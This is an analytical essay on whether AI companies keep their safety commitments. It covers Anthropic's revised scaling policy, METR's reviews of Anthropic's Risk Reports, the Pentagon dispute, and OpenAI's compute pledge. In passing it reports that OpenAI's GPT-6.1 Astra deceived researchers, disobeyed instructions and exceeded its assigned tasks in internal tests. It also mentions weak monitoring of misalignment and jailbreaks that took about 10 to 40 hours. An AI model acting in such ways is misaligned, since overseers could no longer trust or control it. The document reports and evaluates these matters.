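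Anthropic's third reason is that governments didn't follow. It had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, officials would be helping to put in place the safeguards that no firm could manage alone. Other firms did publish frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months, but US federal policy moved toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the highest safeguards may be out of reach without government help. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

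A further reason, Williams and Freund report, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A promise that is too burdensome to keep can make the firm's own risk assessments less honest. This is a serious problem for any rule under which the firm that bears the penalty also decides whether it is due. Letting someone else decide could also fix it.

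The example also shows what Anthropic gave up. Two committed firms could both wait or both release, and in either case neither would gain by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them only if competitors do better or it has a clear lead. If every firm copied the new rule, each would wait for strong evidence that the others had strengthened their safeguards first.

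### What the critics object to

The critics mainly complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm. In its own summary, Anthropic described a commitment not to train or release dangerous models without safeguards, and left the exception in a footnote. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended policies of this kind in an essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, as a practical way to get AI companies to commit to pausing. Williams and Freund agree that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

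Some people relied on Anthropic's safety framework. Other firms modeled their own frameworks on it, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the same ideas. Amodei says that responsible practices helped Anthropic recruit, so some employees probably turned down other offers partly because of promises like those in the framework.

Critics can also ask why Anthropic didn't wait and use the old exception, which already covered a rival that moved ahead without safeguards. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it wrote that no developer had yet had to pause while others carried on, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for. By rewriting the policy in advance, Anthropic avoided having to point to a specific rival and take the case to the US government, as using the exception would have required.

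Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their largest worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Previously, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then defending the release won't have the same effect.

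They also fear that other firms will use the change as an excuse to loosen their own rules without adding anything in return. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. They argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

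They do value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover models that the public can't use yet. They note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Overall, they judge that openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one the firm won't honor.

That judgment is reasonable about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but it depends on an assumption that largely supports the critics, that Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund say they had thought a pause unlikely all along. If they were right, the old clause was close to cheap talk, and for more than two years Anthropic had trust it hadn't earned. If they were wrong, the public lost a real restraint. Neither possibility reflects well on Anthropic, though the second would at least mean its original promise was sincere.

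### Other firms' frameworks and the Seoul promises

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and during development if a model reaches "Critical".

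The 2025 revision also added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

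OpenAI's exception is closer to Anthropic's old footnote than to version 3.0, because strong safeguards remain the default. It is also easier to check, because it depends on a rival's release, which is public, while Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what competitors are developing in private. OpenAI still judges all of the conditions itself. But its agreement with California lets the Foundation's safety committee demand precautions that its own thresholds wouldn't require, and Anthropic's trustees have no equivalent power.

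Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", which serve the same purpose as Anthropic's thresholds. In February 2025 Google described some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Google thus took much the same position a year before Anthropic did in version 3.0. It had less to lose by doing so, because it had never promised to pause in such plain terms.

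All three firms were among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Williams and Freund count 12 firms with frameworks as of March 2026, a year after the deadline, all of them among the 20 signatories. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and published a finished version in August 2025.

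Counting published frameworks overstates the signatories' commitment, since a firm can borrow most of the text from others. The Seoul text also included a stricter commitment that, in extreme cases, the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is difficult to reconcile with that. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds, but it no longer names any level of risk at which it would stop regardless of what its rivals were doing.

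### The first test of version 3.0

The new policy depends on honest reporting, so outside reviews are the best evidence of how it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several. Anthropic allowed these reviews before its own rules required any, which counts in its favor.

The first came in May 2026, when METR (2026) examined the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's initial Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

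Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much more elaborate. Its section on misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, sets out eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that monitoring would probably prevent harm from milder forms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material withheld from the public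 version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from the unredacted report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review or cut any part of it. It made a small but real sacrifice by doing neither, because the findings were unwelcome and the company filed for its stock-market listing a few days later.

METR's reviews in November concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely.

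To illustrate a doubled pace, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, one year would bring two such years of progress, a gain of 81 times. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast to keep this up. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and the easy ideas run out sooner. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

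In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted report was less definite. The central estimate in that report was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

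METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking it hadn't. The public wording was technically accurate, but it would have left readers thinking the threshold was further off than Anthropic's own analysis implied.

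METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on far more access, including internal benchmark scores and staff interviews. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well above and below the threshold.

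Outsiders could not have worked this out. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once and then returned to its old rate, and that only the internal models rule this out. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions may be justified, and METR was free to disclose that they existed, but they leave the public relying on METR's word for the main conclusion.

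Anthropic's position changed quickly after it filed for its listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared versions of the filing. On October 26 the company warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news first appeared in a document for investors, and companies can be sued for leaving important information out of such documents.

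It is unclear whether this counts for or against the policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had predicted that if an AI lab crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, it would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, a week before the date the August report covers, gives his prediction some support because it made the threshold harder to meet. Under the new wording, AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors kept the overall pace from increasing. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define.

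But four months later Anthropic declared that it had met even the narrower threshold. This fits the argument that a firm will report more honestly when reporting burdens it less, because the declaration now obliges Anthropic to do very little that it wasn't already doing. It must pursue its security research projects, keep complete records of its AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It must assess its models' alignment systematically, and its in-house search for jailbreaks must outperform the bounty program, as it already had in October. It must also report on all of this in Risk Reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

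None of these obligations requires a pause. Under version 2.2, the same finding would have required Anthropic to secure its models against theft by states, and to stop if it couldn't, unless it invoked the exception for a rival that had moved ahead. Anthropic withdrew that rule less than nine months before it announced that it had met the threshold. This timing is the most important fact for judging the old promise, because Anthropic withdrew the rule before it could impose a burden on that scale.

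It is also unclear which of the remaining rules now apply. The promises to delay a model concern highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold. The day before the November 10 filing, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, but called that assessment uncertain. The promise for a firm in the lead also covers models that Anthropic will develop imminently, but only if no competitor is close behind. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it expects to bring the doubling, or when, so outsiders can't tell when the stricter rules should begin.

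## Refused contracts, delayed models and compute pledges

When a firm refuses a contract or delays a model, it knowingly gives something up, whereas a safety framework states what it intends to do. But that decision does not bind the firm afterwards. It can turn down a contract in February and sign it in March without amending a charter or winning a vote.

A loss is stronger evidence of a firm's commitment when the loss is large, the firm had a choice, and an uncommitted firm would have been unlikely to accept the same loss for another reason.

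### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use let the department apply Claude to foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not to mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

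According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline on February 24, 2026: it had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's contractors and other agencies. The label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

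Losing the agreement was a small loss for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, and Particle News puts the company's annualized revenue in February at roughly $14 billion. The designation threatened far more. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be about a fifth of the February rate.

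Anthropic gave its customers a different account of the damage. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on March 5 that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Both statements can be true, because the department's formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, which told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. But Anthropic had reason to stress the harm in court and play it down to customers.

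The actual loss is hard to measure because the California court blocked the measures on March 26. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. By June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue still grew to $47 billion within months, and Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion.

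Growth after the refusal doesn't make the decision any less costly, because Anthropic had to decide without knowing the outcome. If it saw a one in three chance of losing $3 billion because the government carried out its threat and the courts allowed it, the expected loss was $1 billion, ten times what the agreement could pay in a year.

Anthropic also had a choice. Hegseth had told the company that it could avoid the designation by signing, and it had to decide on that basis. The judge in California found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it, and read the government's filings as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have prevented the punishment. If so, Anthropic was punished partly for speaking out, which was also its choice.

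A firm with no real commitment might have refused for the publicity, or to please staff and recruits. LightSource notes that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on February 28, the day after the dispute came to a head. But other AI companies could have sought the same goodwill, and Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the department's many other vendors had ever raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

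If Anthropic had signed, outsiders would also have had trouble blaming it for any particular use, because the two limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. Some of the other vendors may have thought the terms acceptable, but their conduct is still the best available guide to what a firm interested mainly in revenue would have done. The refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic would give up a lot of money rather than allow these two uses.

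Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence of how it will act on other issues. On February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, the company published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which dropped its general promise to stop. In the same week, it held to one limit at considerable risk and abandoned another. A firm's willingness to lose money can vary a lot from one issue to the next, so outsiders who assume it is constant may trust the firm on the wrong subjects.

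The refusal also did not commit Anthropic to refusing again. Negotiations continued after the designation, and on March 4 a senior department official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic's public declaration that no amount of intimidation or punishment would change its position constrained it a little, because it would make a later retreat more embarrassing.

### How the courts have changed the price

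Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. It won in California, where the judge ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process.

Anthropic has so far lost in Washington. In April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend its designation as a supply chain risk, noting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to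 rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on November 20 that the court would probably agree.

The majority in Washington accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security work that its contract allowed. Turning down a powerful customer on principle makes a company look more trustworthy to people worried about AI, but it may also lead that customer to expect the company to put its principles ahead of its contract.

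Anthropic also warned investors in its October prospectus that its safety views could bring more trouble of this kind, in the form of "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning doesn't show how likely this is, but it does inform new shareholders of the risk.

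### A withdrawal that Anthropic did not choose

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1, as Lawfare recounted in October. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $47 billion amounts to about $2.4 billion over those 19 days. If the two models accounted for a fifth of that, the withdrawal would have cost about $490 million, more than twice the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

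This loss is not evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because a committed firm and an uncommitted one would both have obeyed the order. Fortune reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the control, so the company clearly did not want to withdraw the models. That is little evidence against it, because a committed firm that believed its models were safe would have argued too.

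The government also imposed the February penalty, but Anthropic had been offered a way to avoid it. In June, the company had no lawful alternative to withdrawing the models. It could have turned the forced withdrawal into a signal by doing more than the order required, such as by keeping the models off the market after July 1 until outside testers had examined them.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

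Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody is known to have ordered the company to cancel the release. Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, told the *Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards.

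OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and two more models, Sol and Luna, only the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI therefore lost between two and six weeks of selling a better model, along with whatever it had spent on GPT-6.1 Astra and could not reuse. This could easily amount to hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is much less than OpenAI would lose by permanently abandoning a model without replacing it.

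A firm that had made no commitment would also have had good reasons to do the same. Businesses don't want to give a model access to their files and accounts if it deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was also under investigation over the Hugging Face attack and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A second incident involving a model that had already failed its tests would have been very expensive in court.

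The decision is still some evidence of commitment. An uncommitted firm could have released the model with a warning or with limited capabilities, and some firms under competitive pressure would have. The evidence would be stronger if the danger had been one that customers don't notice or pay to avoid, such as a small chance that the model could help someone build a weapon.

Outsiders also don't know how often AI companies abandon models. If a firm routinely drops versions that perform badly, which the public would normally never hear about, one more such decision is ordinary quality control. The decision also covered only release, so by itself it doesn't prevent OpenAI from using the model internally, and the Hugging Face attack began during the company's own testing.

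### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, made a smaller sacrifice in training Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it released the model in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far more capable at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33%. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made. The removal doesn't seem to have hurt general ability much, since Sebastian Raschka found in December that the model led open-weight models on a broad index of AI progress.

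As far as is publicly known, Moonshot chose to do this, but an uncommitted firm might have done it too, because few ordinary customers pay for skill at breaking into computers. Moonshot also publishes its models' weights, so it can't cut off a criminal who has downloaded them or add a filter later. If a serious attack were traced to Kimi, foreign governments might ban it and companies might drop it. Losing 9.5 points on one test is a small loss compared with that risk.

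Anyone can run the published model and confirm its score of about 81%, but checking the 90.5% would require the version trained on the removed material, which Moonshot has an obvious reason not to release. People who have the weights can also train the model further on hacking material, so some of the protection may not last.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot gave something up when they made these decisions, or soon after. In July 2023 OpenAI instead promised to give up computing power over the next four years. It said it would dedicate 20% of what it had secured to date to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It announced a Superalignment team to do this work, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike.

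*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The people who spoke to *Fortune* also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. The wording allowed very different amounts, so OpenAI could have kept its word and still given the team a tiny share of its computing capacity. Suppose it had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and doubled that every year, reaching 800 in the fourth year. If it set aside 20 units for the whole period, the team's share would fall from 20% to 2.5%. If it instead spread the 20 units over the four years, at 5 a year, the share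 would fall from 5% to 0.6%.

After US senators asked about the pledge in 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The new promise dropped the 2023 baseline, which could make the amount much larger. But it also covered a broader category of work than the original research problem, one that might include testing products and filtering harmful requests. Every AI company has to do some of that to sell its products, so a firm with no commitment to safety could meet much of the new promise with work it would do anyway.

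OpenAI made the pledge voluntarily, but an uncommitted firm would also have had good reason to make it. The announcement cost almost nothing on the day, and it helped OpenAI recruit researchers and win goodwill while governments were starting to write rules for AI. Quek identified this weakness in installment costs, which a firm can stop paying once it has the benefit.

Breaking the pledge did OpenAI some harm. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and people still bring up the episode when they discuss whether to believe the company. But the harm came only because insiders talked. OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its computing power, so if the insiders had kept quiet, outsiders could have gone on believing that a fifth of it was going to safety research.

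## How far to change trust when a commitment is kept, weakened or dropped

Outsiders who learn that a firm has kept, weakened or dropped a commitment can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to decide how much to change their trust in it. The answer depends on how much they trusted the firm before and how much more likely one type of firm was than the other to act that way.

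### Working out the change

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 60% chance that a firm is committed is the same as odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the firm is committed, divided by its probability if the firm is uncommitted. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Dividing the new odds by the new odds plus one turns them back into a probability.

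Suppose outsiders think a firm is 60% likely to be committed. One of its safety promises becomes expensive to keep, and the firm openly revises it and explains why. If a committed firm would do this 40% of the time and an uncommitted firm 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. The odds that the firm is committed fall from 1.5 to 0.75, so trust falls from 60% to about 43%.

Another firm, also trusted at 60%, deletes a promise from a document that hardly anyone reads and doesn't announce the change. If a committed firm would do this 10% of the time and an uncommitted firm 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is one sixth. The odds that the firm is committed fall from 1.5 to 0.25, so trust falls to 20%.

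These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either type of firm revises its promises, but they help show what people disagree about. Someone who thinks both types were equally likely to make the open revision shouldn't change their trust. Someone who thinks a committed firm would have made it only 20% of the time should end up at 27%.

If the firm in the first example had kept its expensive promise, trust would have risen from 60% to 82%, because a committed firm would keep it 60% of the time and an uncommitted one 20%. Trust rises much less when a promise is easy to keep. If committed firms keep it in 99% of years and uncommitted firms in 97%, one year of keeping it raises trust from 60% by about half a point, and ten years in a row raise it only to about 65%.

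### People who saw it coming

Before the firm in the first example decided, outsiders should have put the chance of an open revision at 56% and the chance of a kept promise at 44%. A revision would lower their trust by 17 points, and a kept promise would raise it by 22. Weighted by their chances, these changes cancel out. This is always the case, because anyone who expects their trust to fall on average should have lowered it already.

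Someone who was nearly sure of the change should therefore barely revise their trust when it happens. Suppose they trust the firm at 60% but are 95% sure it will drop the promise, because almost any firm would. If the firm kept the promise, their trust could rise by at most 40 points. A 5% chance of that rise can balance a fall of at most about 2 points when the firm drops the promise.

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, Williams and Freund worried less than others did, partly because they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. People who had taken the promise literally had much more trust to lose, and both reactions could be reasonable.

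Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has a fairly good claim to have predicted Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, though such claims are easy to make afterwards. In comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defense of the change by the Anthropic employee who led it, Habryka recalls telling people for years that the company could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would change the requirement to do so before having to meet it. He and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had also set up a prediction market on whether the policy would force a pause, and by April 2026 the market's estimate was about zero.

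The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had any faith in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. When Mowshowitz's critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* appeared on LessWrong, one reader wanted to give Yudkowsky credit for this but asked where he had called the policy empty in advance. The reader was right to ask, because a forecast earns credit only if it was on record before the event.

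### Three beliefs that can move separately

The examples so far concern only whether the firm is committed. A broken promise is also evidence of how well that kind of commitment device works and how much to trust similar promises from other firms.

Trust in a firm's board and trust in its structure can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's board gave outsiders reason to trust it less when it proposed to end the nonprofit's control. But after two attorneys general got the plan reversed, outsiders had reason to trust nonprofit control more, at least where state officials can enforce it.

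Anthropic's revision should probably lower trust in frameworks that firms write for themselves more than it lowers trust in Anthropic. If Anthropic isn't committed to safety, the revision shows that such a framework won't stop a firm that wants to go ahead. If it is committed, the revision shows that even a firm that cares about safety won't always be stopped by one. So people who still trust Anthropic's intentions should be especially doubtful about these frameworks. Karnofsky more or less accepts this, writing that he doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy.

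Suppose outsiders gave a 50% chance that a self-written rule can bind a firm under heavy pressure. If Anthropic's revision had a 20% chance of happening when such rules can bind and an 80% chance when they can't, outsiders should now lower their estimate to 20%. How much they should lower it for other firms' frameworks depends on the cause of the revision. If they think it equally likely that those frameworks share the weakness or that Anthropic's case was peculiar, their estimate for the others should fall from 50% to 35%. Anthropic blamed competition, which every developer faces, so its revision is more informative about its rivals than one caused by, say, a cash shortage would be.

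A self-written rule can still make a firm work harder, though that is much less than making it stop. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much more resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions. That work needed many busy teams to cooperate, and he thinks it would not have happened without a publicly declared goal. He says the policy worked mostly because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who put it at risk met resistance. Habryka doubted that the result would stop a serious attacker, guessing that a jailbreak takes about ten hours of effort. But his main example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections didn't cover at the time. The researchers who found that jailbreak replied that their later method for biological questions took around 40 hours and had since been patched.

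Outsiders may also need to hold separate beliefs about a firm's intent on different subjects, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. If the refusal had a likelihood ratio of 2 and the dropped promise 0.5, multiplying them would leave trust at its original 60%, as if neither had happened. Keeping one belief about military uses and another about the AI race avoids this.

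### What makes a revision worse evidence

Five features of a change should lower trust further, each because it is more typical of an uncommitted firm.

1. The firm made it just before the promise would have applied. A firm can discover that a rule is badly designed at any time, but a firm that only wants to escape the cost has most reason to act when the cost is about to arrive.
2. The firm didn't announce it. Explaining a good reason costs little, so silence mostly helps a firm that has none.
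3. The firm put nothing in its place. A firm that still worries about the danger will look for another way to reduce it.
4. The people who decided stood to gain. They might have made the same choice whether or not their reasons were good, so the choice says little about the reasons.
5. Staff had told people that the promise was firmer than it was. The firm then gained trust, and perhaps employees, from a promise it wasn't really making.

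xAI's exit from its benefit charter has the second, third and fourth features. Anthropic clearly avoided the second, since it announced the change and explained it at length, and it mostly avoided the third by adding the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, says that staff could follow early discussion of something similar from January 2025. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic was reacting to one particular model. But Karnofsky also writes that the company's leaders thought their models would quite possibly cross the most demanding thresholds within two years, so the early start doesn't rule out a wish to avoid what the promise would then require. The early discussion also means that for about a year many employees knew the promise might be dropped, while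 people outside the company were still relying on it.

The fourth feature is present. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that critics had written so much without mentioning money, since Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and so was Karnofsky, through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. This financial interest doesn't refute any of Karnofsky's arguments, but it is a reason to check them rather than take his word.

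Most of the argument has been about the fifth. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. The company's own summary was just as firm and mentioned the exception only in a footnote.

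Hubinger says critics have misread him, and that he was explaining where the policy drew its lines, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, but that is hardly the natural reading when the question was whether Anthropic would "actually" pause. Thomas conceded more, writing that much of the original text and many employees' statements, including his own, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected poor judgment.

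Habryka says Karnofsky was careful on this point from early on. Karnofsky thinks there is some truth in the complaint but has seen few specifics about who promised what, and who made important decisions because of it. If a number of people had turned down other jobs because of an assurance about pausing, that would be stronger evidence against Anthropic than a general impression on a forum.

### Whether to hold Anthropic to account

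Karnofsky's defense rests partly on his view that the old policy was doing damage. He says he felt the pressure that Williams and Freund describe to find that models had not crossed a threshold, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. He compares pursuing the old goals to trying to set a world record in a 5K, when aiming for a personal best would produce a faster time. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening is bad, and says "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons".

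He also argues that waiting would have looked worse. If Anthropic had kept the promise until it applied and then used the exception, he thinks other developers would have learned that such promises can be dropped once they become inconvenient. He also doubts that using the exception would have alarmed anyone, because the evidence of danger would still have been ambiguous. He believes that pausing in today's politics would have made Anthropic look deluded and encouraged its rivals.

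He argues that a firm that made the promise only to look good would be little affected by it day to day and would abandon it once it clearly hurt. Such a firm would have no reason to accept the drawbacks of revising it early. If he is right, the likelihood ratio for an early, open revision is closer to 1 than critics assume.

Loosening a rule is probably still some evidence that a firm is uncommitted. An uncommitted firm has every reason a committed firm has to fix a badly designed rule, and it also wants to avoid the burden of keeping the rule. It may prefer to drop a promise quietly well ahead of time, or openly while the stakes still look abstract, rather than break it publicly. Some presumption against loosening is therefore reasonable, though good reasons and good replacements can outweigh it.

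Habryka thinks that the old policy was obviously unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling up its models, but not because of the policy. He still says that "if you break promises you should be held accountable". Mowshowitz (2026) takes the same view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but says that the admission doesn't spare it the consequences.

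These two judgments are compatible because they answer different questions. Whether Anthropic should pause depends on what a pause would now achieve, while how outsiders should respond depends partly on what their response teaches every firm to expect if it breaks a promise. In the earlier example, a firm lost 6 by backing out of a promise to test its models, and 4 of that came from the expected damage to its reputation. If outsiders forgive any revision that comes with a good explanation, the loss falls to 2, and a firm that could gain 4 by skipping the tests will skip them and provide a good explanation.

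Anthropic revised its commitment mainly because conditions had turned unfavorable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, told the company's staff that the whole purpose of a commitment is to be reliable in such conditions.

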